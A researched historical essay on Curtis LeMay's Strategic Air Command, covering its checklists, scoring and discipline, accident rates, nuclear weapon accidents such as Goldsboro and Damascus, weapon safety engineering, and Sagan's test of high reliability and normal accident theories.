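# Curtis LeMay's Strategic Air Command as a Case in Safety Culture

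## What was Strategic Air Command, and how did LeMay change it?

Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the US Air Force command that operated nuclear bombers, and later land-based missiles, from 1946 to 1992. General Curtis LeMay ran it from October 1948 to June 1957. He imposed checklists, constant drills and harsh penalties for error, and over those years the command's rate of flying accidents fell steeply. But both during and after his tenure, SAC aircraft crashed with nuclear weapons aboard, and also dropped and lost nuclear weapons. Historians and political scientists have long argued over whether SAC is an example to copy or a warning, and people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently joined the debate.

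"Always/never" is the requirement that a nuclear weapon always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because an extra safety switch makes an accidental explosion less likely but adds a part that can fail in wartime. "Broken arrow" is the US military's code name for a serious accident involving a nuclear weapon that does not risk starting a war, such as the crash of a bomber with a bomb aboard. "Safety culture" means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger in daily work, such as whether mechanics report their mistakes or quietly fix them. The phrase came into use after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, decades after LeMay led SAC.

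### The command LeMay took over

SAC began in March 1946 with orders "to conduct long-range offensive operations in any part of the world", but it had little ability to do so. At the end of 1947, only two of its eleven groups were ready to conduct operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century* (2013). Many skilled mechanics, who could earn more as civilians, had left in the post-war demobilisation. The first commander, General George Kenney, gave speeches and left the daily running to his deputy, Clements McMullen, who tried to cover the shortage by training everyone to do everyone else's job. In *The SAC Mentality*, Deaile (2015) quotes a pilot of the period who recalled that pilots did the work of navigators and bombardiers, and that no one was fully trained in any of it.

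In 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to fly with SAC crews. Lindbergh flew more than 100 hours with crews from six bases and reported on 14 September. He wrote that SAC was training to the standards of the mass bomber fleets of the Second World War, although a single aircraft could now do the damage of a whole air force. He wanted stable crews, better people and more bombing practice. A week later Vandenberg stopped the cross-training and decided to replace Kenney with LeMay, who had led bombers over Germany and Japan.

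LeMay took command on 19 October 1948 and later recalled that he found no real war plan. What existed did not list targets, timing or the units that would attack. LeMay and his staff told most such stories decades later, and they had some interest in making the earlier command look bad. Lindbergh's report is better evidence, since he wrote it at the time and had no stake in LeMay's success.

### The mock raid on Dayton

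SAC's bombing looked superb on paper because the crews had, in effect, made their practice runs easy enough to do well on. They flew at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, well below combat altitude, because their radar sets worked badly higher up. They aimed at large reflectors in the ocean, which stood out clearly on the screen.

LeMay therefore set a different one. In mid-January 1949 he ordered every SAC bomber that could fly to make a simulated attack on Wright Field, at Dayton, Ohio, by radar from 30,000 feet. Not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed, and LeMay called it "just about the darkest night in American aviation history". Some aircraft broke down before reaching Dayton, and many crews had no practice at that altitude.

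The raid's result can hardly have surprised LeMay. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile, 2007), a doctoral dissertation by a former B-52 commander, notes that when LeMay toured his bases in December, he asked few questions about operations because he expected to learn the answer within a month. The raid gave him a baseline, and it gave people who had thought they were doing fine a result they could not explain away. He then rebuilt the command one unit at a time, beginning with the 509th Bomb Group, which had dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. New leaders cleared out its warehouses, stocked the parts it needed and fitted out its aircraft before SAC turned to the next group.

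### Checklists, scores and penalties

LeMay had written manuals for each crew position during the war, and at SAC he extended the practice to every job. A bombardier could not join a crew until he knew his manual by heart. Air Force regulations called for checklists for taxi, take-off and landing, but SAC required them for every phase of flight. Before each flight, the aircraft commander and the flight engineer worked through a list of 600 items. Crews of large aircraft usually run such lists by challenge and response. One person reads out an item, a second checks or sets the control and reports its actual state, and the reader continues only after hearing the right answer. This way, a step is missed only if both people overlook it.

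To keep procedures the same everywhere, LeMay told each wing in November 1948 to appoint a standardisation crew, or lead crew. From June to August 1949, 36 of the best B-29 crews went through a new Lead Crew School in New Mexico, then returned to their wings to train the other crews. Bombing results counted for only 40 percent of a crew's score, so a lucky hit by the wrong method was not enough to do well. The rest depended on technique, meaning whether the crew had followed the checklist, and on how the commander handled the crew.

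Practice bombing became realistic and nearly continuous. At a radar bomb scoring site, operators followed a radio signal from the approaching bomber and worked out how close to the target its bomb would have landed. SAC had twelve sites, and in December 1948 it ordered them to stay open around the clock and to score 8,000 runs a month instead of 1,000. Crews practiced on American cities that resembled their Soviet targets. LeMay estimated that they flew about 600 mock raids a year on San Francisco.

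SAC's bombers missed their targets by an average of 3,679 feet at the start of 1949. By the end of the year, the average was 2,928 feet for medium bombers and 2,268 feet for heavy ones, improvements of 20 and 38 percent. Both Deaile and Air & Space Forces Magazine repeat a claim that scores had improved by 500 percent by 1950, which must use a different measure. LeMay's operations chief, John Montgomery, told a conference of Air Force commanders in April 1950 that the miss distance had halved. That is still impressive, but the difference between these claims is a reason to treat SAC's round numbers with care.

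The operational readiness inspection came once a year, almost always without warning. A team landed at a base, told the wing commander to carry out his war plan as an exercise, and watched. Commanders advanced if they did well and were moved to other jobs if they failed. LeMay wanted his own visits to be a surprise too. In June 1950, angry that a group commander had known he was coming, he forbade his staff to announce him.

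Between inspections, SAC scored every unit on bombing, navigation, supply, maintenance and many other areas, each with its own weight. If supply was poor across the command, LeMay gave it more weight so that the wings would work to improve it. Each commander could see how his unit compared with the others, and LeMay replaced those who did not improve a bad score. By eight every morning, LeMay was reading the previous night's count of aircraft and crews ready for war.

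LeMay also rewarded good work quickly. In late 1949 he asked for authority to promote outstanding officers on the spot, outside the Air Force's normal system, and he had it within two months. According to Deaile, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the top 15 percent of crews in a wing were eligible, and the members of a crew gained and lost their new ranks together. If the navigator broke a leg and the crew dropped off the ready list, everybody went back to their old rank. The scheme outlived LeMay's command, peaking at more than 900 promotions in 1959 and ending in 1965. It gave each crew member a strong motive to catch a colleague's mistake in time, but presumably also gave the whole crew a motive to keep quiet about mistakes that nobody outside the aircraft had seen.

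### One crew's day

An invented B-50 crew living under SAC's actual rules in 1950 would have met all these measures at once. The telephone rings at the aircraft commander's house, where SAC requires him to stay close enough to answer within six rings. An inspection team has landed, and the wing must practice going to war. The crew members arrive wearing sidearms and pass through the fence and the identity checks. They need little briefing on the target because SAC assigned it to them long ago, and they have studied its folder and bombed it repeatedly in a radar trainer.

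At the aircraft, the commander and the flight engineer start on the 600 items of their checklist. One item requires firefighting equipment to be in position before the first engine starts. One man reads the item aloud, and the other checks and answers. If the equipment is missing, the engines stay off until somebody brings it, even though inspectors are timing the wing and the colonel could lose his job over the result. The checklist matters most when the crew has a reason to skip an item. The bomber then climbs to 30,000 feet, with the crew on oxygen, and makes a practice bombing run on an American city. A scoring site records the distance by which it misses the target. That figure counts toward the crew's standing and the wing's rating, and eventually affects promotions and demotions.

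### What happened after a crash

When a wing had an accident, its commander had to fly to SAC headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, and explain it to LeMay. LeMay grew tired of hearing that the dead or disgraced pilot had been the best in the unit. He thought the best pilots used checklists, and too many of the others considered themselves above them. Montgomery recalled that people were penalised for breaking procedure even if they had never had an accident. This is the system's most interesting feature for safety, because most organisations punish people for crashes but overlook shortcuts that happen to end well.

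LeMay also pressed the generals above wing level. In a letter dated 21 July 1949, LeMay (1949) told the head of the Fifteenth Air Force that SAC had had fourteen accidents in June, eleven of them in that general's command, and instructed him to "Do something." The letter circulates online without a clear provenance, though it is consistent with what else is known about LeMay.

Later writers call this sort of regime "zero-defect" discipline, meaning one that treats any error as unacceptable. The term postdates LeMay's command, having begun as a quality-control slogan in American missile factories in the early 1960s, but the attitude already existed at SAC. The joke "to err is human, to forgive is not SAC policy" became part of the command's lore. LeMay still took this attitude in 1974, when he told an incoming SAC commander not to let history remember him for a single mistake.

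Deaile traces the attitude to an assumption LeMay set out to instill in every member of the command, that SAC was already at war. This assumption led to policies with visible effects. A 1950 Time cover story described officers wearing sidearms at their desks and mechanics working on bombers with guns beside them. Safety mattered as a means of preserving aircraft that SAC might need the next morning. LeMay's methods therefore served the "always" half of always/never, and served the "never" half only where the two happened to coincide.

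### The accident rate

Strategic Air Command had about 65 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1948 and about 9 by the end of 1956, according to the most commonly quoted figures. If both figures are right, the rate fell by about 86 percent.

Both figures are less certain than they look, because they come from a memoir and magazines. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the 65. Deaile, who relies on LeMay's memoir, gives "more than sixty" accidents per 100,000 hours after a 65 percent increase, so the 65 may partly come from confusing the percentage with the rate. The 9 appears in a popular profile, Magzter's *General Curtis LeMay*, which also gives "over 60" for 1948. If the rate started at 60 instead of 65, it still fell by 85 percent. The official record is the Air Force's statistical digest. Its fiscal 1957 edition, released with the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005*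 (2011), contains a table of accident rates by command, and a historian who wanted an exact figure would start there.

It is harder to tell whether LeMay's methods caused this improvement, because the whole Air Force was getting safer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004), the Air Force's accident rate was 44.22 in 1947 and first dropped below 10 twelve years later, so in 1956 it was still at least 10, a fall of at most 77 percent. If SAC's rate had fallen by 77 percent, it would have gone from 65 to about 15. The general trend could therefore explain at most about 50 of SAC's 56 points of improvement, leaving at least about 6 for the command's own methods. If the Air Force's rate in 1956 was well above 10, SAC's methods account for more. The comparison is also rough because the starting years differ by one, the definitions of a serious accident may not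 match exactly, and the Air Force total includes SAC's aircraft, so some of the general trend was LeMay's own doing.

The timing of SAC's safety improvement supports giving LeMay credit for it. Deaile, following SAC's official history, writes that the command had the lowest accident rate in the Air Force after two years under him. That would be around the end of 1950, before SAC had any jet bombers, so better aircraft cannot explain the improvement. The command was still flying wartime B-29s, the closely related B-50, and the ten-engined B-36, which one wing commander remembered as a "struggling beast" that he kept in the air until practically all the engines quit.

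The first of those two years went badly, however. Besides the fourteen accidents of June 1949, repeated crashes led to the grounding of the entire B-29 fleet. Deaile places the grounding in LeMay's second month, but the newspaper report he cites is dated 19 November 1949, thirteen months into LeMay's command. If the newspaper's date is right, LeMay's changes had not stopped the crashes after more than a year, and the improvement came late and quickly.

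Several other things changed in the same period:

- SAC got first call on the Air Force's people, money and spare parts, after LeMay argued for that priority in December 1948. A bomber with the right parts breaks down less often, whatever its crew reads aloud.
- Crews stayed together and stayed in. Re-enlistment reached 70 percent within LeMay's first year, against 40 percent in the Army. Better housing probably helped. At one Nebraska base, only 100 of the 327 servicemen living off the base had satisfactory homes when LeMay inspected it.
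- Accidents had just jumped when he arrived. An unusually bad year tends to give way to a better one under any commander.
- Missions grew longer. Take-off and landing are the dangerous parts of most flights, and a 32-hour practice mission of the kind B-36 crews flew from Greenland has one of each. Eight four-hour flights add up to the same hours with eight of each. A rate per flying hour can therefore fall although no single take-off has become safer.

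LeMay brought about much of this himself, including the housing and the priority for parts, so he deserves much of the credit for whatever SAC gained beyond the general trend. The evidence doesn't establish that checklists and fear of LeMay were responsible, because nobody tested the effect of discipline separately from that of spare parts.

The number of accidents can also rise while the accident rate falls, if flying hours grow fast enough. Yearly flying hours for the B-47, the jet that made up most of SAC's bomber force in the mid-1950s, rose from about 105,000 in 1953 to 584,000 in 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-47’s Deadly Dominance*. Suppose the accident rate had fallen from 30 per 100,000 hours to 10 over that period. Yearly accidents would still have risen from about 32 to 58. The rate had to fall by 82 percent just to keep the number of accidents level.

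Those two rates are only an illustration. Over the seven years, the B-47 fleet actually had 296 serious mishaps, about one every nine days, and 242 people died. LeMay had left before the last two and a half of those years. The accident rate matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly tomorrow, but nuclear weapon safety depends on the total number of crashes with a bomb aboard, because each one is another chance for the "never" standard to fail.

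## What went wrong with nuclear weapons in SAC's hands?

American bombers had eight accidents involving nuclear weapons or their parts while LeMay ran SAC, according to the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, compiled in the winter of 1980–81. The other 24 of the 32 accidents it describes happened after he left. The summaries name aircraft types and bases but seldom units, so one or two of the eight bombers may have belonged to another command.

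Bombs of that period could not produce a nuclear explosion without their removable core of nuclear material. The table shows where the core was each time. The last column is a judgement based on the short official descriptions, several of which give no cause.

| Date and place | What failed | Nuclear core | Could a checklist have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 1950, off British Columbia | A B-36 crew had to shut down three engines in icing conditions and dropped the bomb in the sea | Dummy only | Only if ground checks could have found the engine faults |
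| 11 April 1950, Manzano Base, New Mexico | A B-29 hit a mountain three minutes after a night take-off | Aboard, outside the bomb | Possibly, if the crew had strayed from its planned route |
| 13 July 1950, Lebanon, Ohio | A B-50 dived into the ground on a clear day | Absent | Unknown |
| 5 August 1950, Fairfield-Suisun, California | Two propellers of a B-29 ran out of control on take-off, and the landing gear jammed | Absent | Only if ground checks could have found the faults |
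| 10 November 1950, over water outside the United States | A B-50 crew dropped the bomb during an unspecified emergency | Absent | Unknown |
| 10 March 1956, Mediterranean Sea | A B-47 vanished after descending through cloud to refuel | Two cores aboard, no bomb | Unknown |
| 27 July 1956, Lakenheath, England | A B-47 slid off the runway into a bomb store | Absent from aircraft and store | Perhaps the slide, but not the damage to the bombs |
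| 22 May 1957, near Kirtland, New Mexico | A bomb fell from a B-36 while someone was removing its locking pin | Aboard, outside the bomb | No, because procedure required removing the pin |

In five of the eight accidents, the bomb's conventional explosive went off. At Fairfield-Suisun, firefighters fought the burning B-29 for 12 to 15 minutes before the explosion. Nineteen crew members and rescuers died in the crash or the blast, including General Travis, after whom the base is now named. A checklist might have saved some of them, even if it could not have saved the aircraft. When a B-47 burned at an overseas base in January 1958, firefighters had a ten-minute limit for that bomb's explosive and withdrew when the time ran out.

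The official summary of the 1956 runway crash doesn't name the base. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical commentary on the summaries, identifies it as Lakenheath and adds that the crash killed the four crewmen. The bomb store held three Mark 6 bombs, each with about 8,000 pounds of TNT. Better flying might have kept the B-47 on the runway, but pilot procedures didn't address the other hazard, which was that the store stood where a sliding aircraft could reach it.

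At Kirtland, the crew's procedure helped to cause the accident. A pin locked the bomb's release mechanism in flight, but standard practice was to remove it for take-off and landing so that the crew could drop the bomb in an emergency instead of landing a crippled aircraft with it stuck aboard. Removing the pin also made an accidental release more likely. The B-36 was at 1,700 feet on its approach when the bomb, which the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) identifies as a Mark 17 hydrogen bomb, fell through the closed bay doors. Its explosive blew a crater 25 feet across.

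LeMay's demand for realistic training may also have added to the risk. The B-36 lost in February 1950 was flying a simulated combat mission, and the B-50 that crashed in Ohio was on a training flight. In its introduction to the summaries, the Department of Defense states that training flights never carry nuclear weapons, which may have been true in 1981 but was not true in 1950.

The list shows no accidents between November 1950 and March 1956. This gap fits SAC's falling accident rate, but it could also reflect poor records. The government's researchers thought it unlikely that they had missed an early accident, but they admitted that reporting rules had varied. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) report that the official total had already grown from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then to 32. They complain that it still omits four missile accidents at Johnston Island in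 1962. The bomb dropped in November 1950 was one of the late additions.

### Why none of these bombs could cause a nuclear explosion

An implosion bomb surrounds its core with a shell of conventional explosive. Detonators set off the shell at many points at once, and the blast compresses the core evenly until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Without the core, the explosive compresses only natural uranium, which cannot sustain such a reaction, so the bomb explodes as a large conventional one and scatters some weakly radioactive metal. At Manzano and Kirtland the core was on the aircraft but outside the bomb, where an explosion would push it away instead of compressing it.

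Crews were supposed to keep the core out of the bomb until the last moment, often inserting it on the way to the target. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Plummer and Greenwood call this separation "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. Both were engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. This separation was the main reason LeMay's SAC had no accidental nuclear explosions. It depended on crews following a rule, but they could hardly break it by oversight, since inserting a core took deliberate work.

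That work also took time, which military planners feared they would not have in a surprise attack. Designers therefore built the core permanently into the bomb, creating the sealed-pit weapon. The military's top officers were still working out rules for these weapons in early 1958, months after LeMay had left SAC, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). One of their papers required SAC to keep part of its force fully armed and on continual alert. SAC also began routine airborne alert flights with sealed weapons aboard, so a crash now involved a complete nuclear weapon.

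Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that an explosion of the conventional charge could now scatter plutonium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and a briefer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". But a 1959 Sandia study concluded that keeping weapons ready for use made safety a matter of "playing percentages", and warned that the other side, or the United States itself, might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

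In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off, scattering plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and spread plutonium across the sea ice. SAC ended its airborne alert that year.

### One-point safety, and what it left out

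A sealed weapon has to be safe even if an accident sets off its explosive. A crash or fire will usually set off the explosive at one place, so the blast reaches the core unevenly and tends to blow it apart instead of compressing it. Designers call a weapon "one-point safe" if such a blast produces practically no nuclear explosion. The official standard dates from 1968 and is reprinted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). If the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must meet this limit without an added safety device.

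One-point safety does not protect against an accident that triggers the bomb's own firing system, which is designed to set off the explosive at every point at once. This nearly happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961, three and a half years after LeMay left SAC. A B-52 on airborne alert broke up in flight and released two four-megaton hydrogen bombs. As the aircraft came apart, lanyards pulled the safety pins from one bomb, as they would have in a real attack. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming steps until a switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped it.

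The other bomb hit the ground at full speed because its parachute did not open. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also wrecked the electrical contacts inside. The National Security Archive adds that this type of switch had failed in other incidents.

Engineers in the 1950s assumed that damage would make a bomb harmless. They expected a fire to melt the solder and break the circuit, and a short circuit to turn the weapon into a dud. Sandia's later tests showed that melted solder could flow back and reconnect wires, and that charred insulation could carry current. In 1972 Sandia developed a design that no longer relied on accidental damage to disable the bomb, and it entered service in 1977.

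Plummer and Greenwood describe a barrier that encloses the parts that fire the detonators and keeps out electrical energy. Energy can get through only by way of two "strong links", tough mechanical switches placed one after the other. Each strong link responds only to its own coded pattern, often 24 steps long, and most lock up after one wrong input. The crew supplies the code for one, and the other must sense the motion of a real flight to the target. Stray current from a broken wire has almost no chance of producing either pattern.

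A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the design includes a "weak link", a part that fails early and without which the bomb cannot detonate. It is often a capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor melts and permanently stops working while the strong links still hold.

### The engineers who wanted to fix the older bombs

Thousands of older weapons lacked these protections. *Command and Control* (2013), by the journalist Eric Schlosser, follows the fight over them. It draws on long interviews with two Sandia engineers, Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens. Peurifoy had worked at Sandia since 1952, and Stevens was the first head of its nuclear safety department. According to PBS's *The Accident Report*, both were shocked to learn how vulnerable the weapons were to accidents.

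Stevens distrusted the usual assurance that the risk of an accidental explosion was one in a million, because nobody had specified what the figure applied to. If it was the risk per weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in a hundred.

Peurifoy took charge of weapon development in September 1973, read the accident reports and concluded that the country was living on borrowed time. New weapons could not enter service without his signature, and he refused to sign for any that lacked the new devices. He had no such power over the older weapons, which belonged to the armed services. In 1974 Sandia's vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to Washington, naming seven types of air-delivered weapon that the services should retire or refit. Stevens's own history of the affair, published by the National Security Archive (2022), describes the response as "mostly delaying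 actions". From 1975 the engineers took a board of burned and crushed bomb parts to their briefings. The display angered some senior officials because, Stevens thought, they saw it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

Stevens also recalled that Sandia staff called one kind of safety device "goofproofers" because it guarded against handling mistakes. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The nickname was tactless, but the reply shows how officers can use zero-defect discipline as an argument against safety equipment, perhaps because their pride in that discipline makes it hard to admit that they need protection from their own crews' mistakes.

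The military had serious reasons for resisting, including readiness. In a February 1959 letter, LeMay's successor at SAC, General Thomas Power, called the chance of an accidental explosion "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and "quick reaction time". Anything that slowed a crew or complicated arming might keep a bomber from striking back in time.

The armed services also feared duds, and experience had given them reason to. Early coded locks had batteries that could run down without warning and leave a weapon locked. In the mid-1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine missile's warhead proved so unreliable that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would explode. After four years of failed repairs, it had to replace every one.

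The cost argument looks weaker. Officials said that refitting old bombs would take money from new weapons. Schlosser reports an estimate of $360 million to refit the Air Force's two most widely used bombs, which is less than 4 percent of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles.

Some of Sandia's own managers also opposed a refit, because it would suggest that the laboratory had made mistakes. Peurifoy later said that his main disagreements had been with them and with the Department of Energy. A 1985 presidential task group found it "distressing" that nobody began modifying weapons until 1984, although the technical means had existed since 1973. The House Armed Services Committee endorsed the group's findings. Work on the widely used Mark 28 bomb then stopped after a year for lack of money. The Air Force's SRAM-A missile,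 whose warhead was on Fowler's list, stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

### Damascus, Arkansas, 1980

The accident at the centre of Schlosser's book happened 23 years after LeMay left SAC, at an underground silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The silo held a Titan II missile with a nine-megaton warhead. The missile used a liquid fuel and a liquid oxidizer that ignite when they touch. On the evening of 18 September 1980, David Powell, an experienced 21-year-old technician, and Jeffrey Plumb, a 19-year-old trainee, came to do a routine pressure check on the oxidizer tank.

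A Titan II maintenance crew had passed through the coded entry procedure and gone down several flights of stairs before noticing that they had left their torque wrench in the truck. SAC had only recently made that tool compulsory for the job. According to The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020), one of them used a ratchet with an eight-pound socket instead of going back. Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015) differs on some details, saying that the substitute tool had been used as a doorstop, but agrees that it was unauthorised. The socket came off, fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's fuel tank, and fuel began pouring into the silo.

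The Air Force had no procedure for such a leak, according to the public broadcaster KPBS. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* reports that an oxidizer leak at the same complex in January 1978 sent a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long across a highway. The Air Force therefore knew that a Titan II could leak, although a punctured fuel tank was a different problem.

With no procedure to follow, SAC's leaders spent eight hours trying to work out how to prevent an explosion and keep control of the warhead. SAC's headquarters was near Omaha, more than 400 miles from the silo. Senior officers had good reason to want control of a decision involving a nuclear warhead, but they depended on reports from the people at the site, who had to wait for answers while fuel vapour built up underground.

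The authorities evacuated the complex and about 1,400 people from the surrounding area, and a team of specialists came from Little Rock Air Force Base. At about three in the morning, the vapour ignited as two technicians who had gone in to investigate were trying to leave. The blast threw the missile out of the silo, killed one member of the team and injured 21 other people. Searchers later found the warhead intact, with no radioactive leak.

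A checklist might well have prevented the first mistake. If one airman had read out "torque wrench" at the truck and the other had answered with the tool in his hand, correcting the mistake would have taken seconds. By the time they noticed, they would have had to climb back to the surface and presumably repeat the entry procedure. A rule is easiest to follow when the check comes before a shortcut becomes tempting. After the puncture, a checklist could do little, because it contains only decisions made in advance and this case had not been planned for.

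The Damascus accident is poor evidence about LeMay. SAC had no Titan IIs when he led it, and neither airman had been born when he left. His admirers can blame the accident on a lapse in discipline, and his critics can blame it on the organisation's relying too much on discipline. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often SAC's mechanics used the wrong tool in the 1950s, but most such shortcuts would have ended harmlessly and left no record.

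### Schlosser's argument and its reception

Schlosser, whose subtitle refers to "the illusion of safety", argues that the United States avoided an accidental nuclear explosion through good engineering, courage, and partly luck. The National Security Archive called the book "extraordinary", and a 2013 post on its blog Unredacted, *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, praised it as a reminder that nuclear weapons are never really safe. The archive had reason to view the book favorably, since Schlosser relied on its collections and thanked it in the book. Stronger support comes from two Sandia reports on Goldsboro, which the government released in much fuller form in 2021. Both confirm that the "safe" setting of one switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

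The Department of Defense stresses in its summaries that no American weapon has ever produced even a partial accidental nuclear explosion, despite severe crashes and fires. The House committee's expert panel praised that record in 1990, but warned against becoming complacent because a system had been successful or lucky. It wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who called a weapon safe.

The record alone is not enough to determine how much luck was involved. Schlosser reports that by the late 1960s accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and that none had detonated. On the simplifying assumption that every fire carried the same independent risk of a nuclear explosion, a risk as high as 12 percent would still leave about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 23 fires caused one.

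## Was SAC a highly reliable organisation?

The absence of accidental nuclear explosions could mean that SAC was well run or that it was lucky. According to high reliability theory, well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the opposing normal accident theory in 1984, arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against formerly classified records of American nuclear operations. His best-known cases date from 1962 and 1968, after LeMay had left SAC.

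### The two theories

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He calls a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand, and tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading. The Goldsboro accident of 1961 had both features, because nobody had planned for an aircraft break-up that would start arming the bomb, and the arming steps ran too fast for any crew to intervene.

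Perrow doubted that more safety devices would help, because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin developed high reliability theory at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011), they had noticed that some hazardous organisations did far better than expected. From the mid-1980s they studied the air traffic control system, a power company, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime.

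Sagan treated this school with respect. In a passage that appears in *High reliability organizations*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, he credits its members with the plausible belief that good design and management can make up for ordinary human failings. The conditions he lists come down to four:

- Leaders give safety a high priority.
- The organisation has redundancy, meaning backups and cross-checks that still work when one part or person fails.
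- Training creates a shared culture of reliability, but the people closest to a danger are free to act.
- The organisation learns from accidents and near misses.

### Why Sagan chose nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons were a harder test of normal accident theory than a badly run factory would be, because their safety record looked excellent. Accidents at such a factory would reveal little, since high reliability theory also predicts them. In his chapter of Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan adds that most observers credited the United States with a highly professional military under strong civilian control. If dangerous failures occurred even there, worse should be expected in other countries.

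Perrow's theory also clearly predicted accidents in this case, because large arsenals are complex and their owners couple them tightly so that they can strike back at once. Sagan added a political element. Some people in an organisation care most about safety, while others want more output, a bigger unit or a promotion. He thought these conflicts explained why organisations build dangerous systems and why they learn so little from failures.

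Sagan had no accidental nuclear explosion or war to study, so his test had to rely on near misses, and how close each one came to disaster is a matter of judgement.

### October 1962

Much of Sagan's evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then LeMay was chief of staff of the Air Force, and General Thomas Power commanded SAC.

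At the start of the crisis, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched the tenth over the Pacific without a warhead, because the test was already scheduled. Leaders in Washington did not know about the launch, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Sagan worried that Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads and mistaken the launch for an attack. But the Soviet Union had no warning satellite in orbit, so it may not have been able to see the launch.

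At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, SAC was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service. Their designers had required launch commands from two separate control centres, but only one was finished. According to Hallsell's *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (2021), Power told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch. Andrus's men wired the critical part of a second control unit into the finished centre, so that a double crew could turn all four keys there. The first missile went on alert on the afternoon of 27 October.

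In Sagan's darker account, the officers gave themselves the ability to launch on their own, in serious violation of the safety rules. During the investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the violation from higher authorities.

Hallsell, the missile wing's own historian, does not mention a cover-up, but he describes a precaution missing from Sagan's summary. SAC had its crews close, disconnect and lock the silo lids, so that a missile launched by accident would explode in its silo. Before a real launch, a maintenance crew would have had to drive out and reconnect the charges that blew the lid open. If the lids stayed disconnected, Sagan's statement that the officers could launch "immediately" is too strong. But in both accounts SAC bypassed a safeguard at the height of the crisis. Hallsell's version is more troubling in one respect, because the pressure to do it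 came from SAC's commander.

On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. No one discovered that a radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack until the expected explosion did not happen. The error was NORAD's, but SAC relied on NORAD's warnings.

Sagan thinks the military learned very little from these incidents. In each case, he writes, higher authorities either never heard of the safety problem or failed to recognise it, and the procedures did not change. American commands then repeated accident-prone operations in October 1973, during a brief nuclear alert over the Arab-Israeli war.

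### The bomber over Thule

The crash of a SAC B-52 near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 is Sagan's best example of a safety measure that created a new danger. Thule had a radar to detect Soviet missiles. If the radar link went dead, SAC would not know whether communications had failed or a Soviet attack had begun. NORAD had therefore placed bomb alarms at the base, which were sensors meant to report a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted a check under its own control, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead to see whether the base had been destroyed.

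The B-52 was on airborne alert with four hydrogen bombs when it caught fire and crashed. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016), but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the aircraft had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar would have gone silent, the bomb alarms would have reported a nuclear blast, and the B-52's crew would not have answered the radio. All three would have pointed to a Soviet attack. A backup is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the system it backs up, and here a single crash could have made all three misleading at once. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this.

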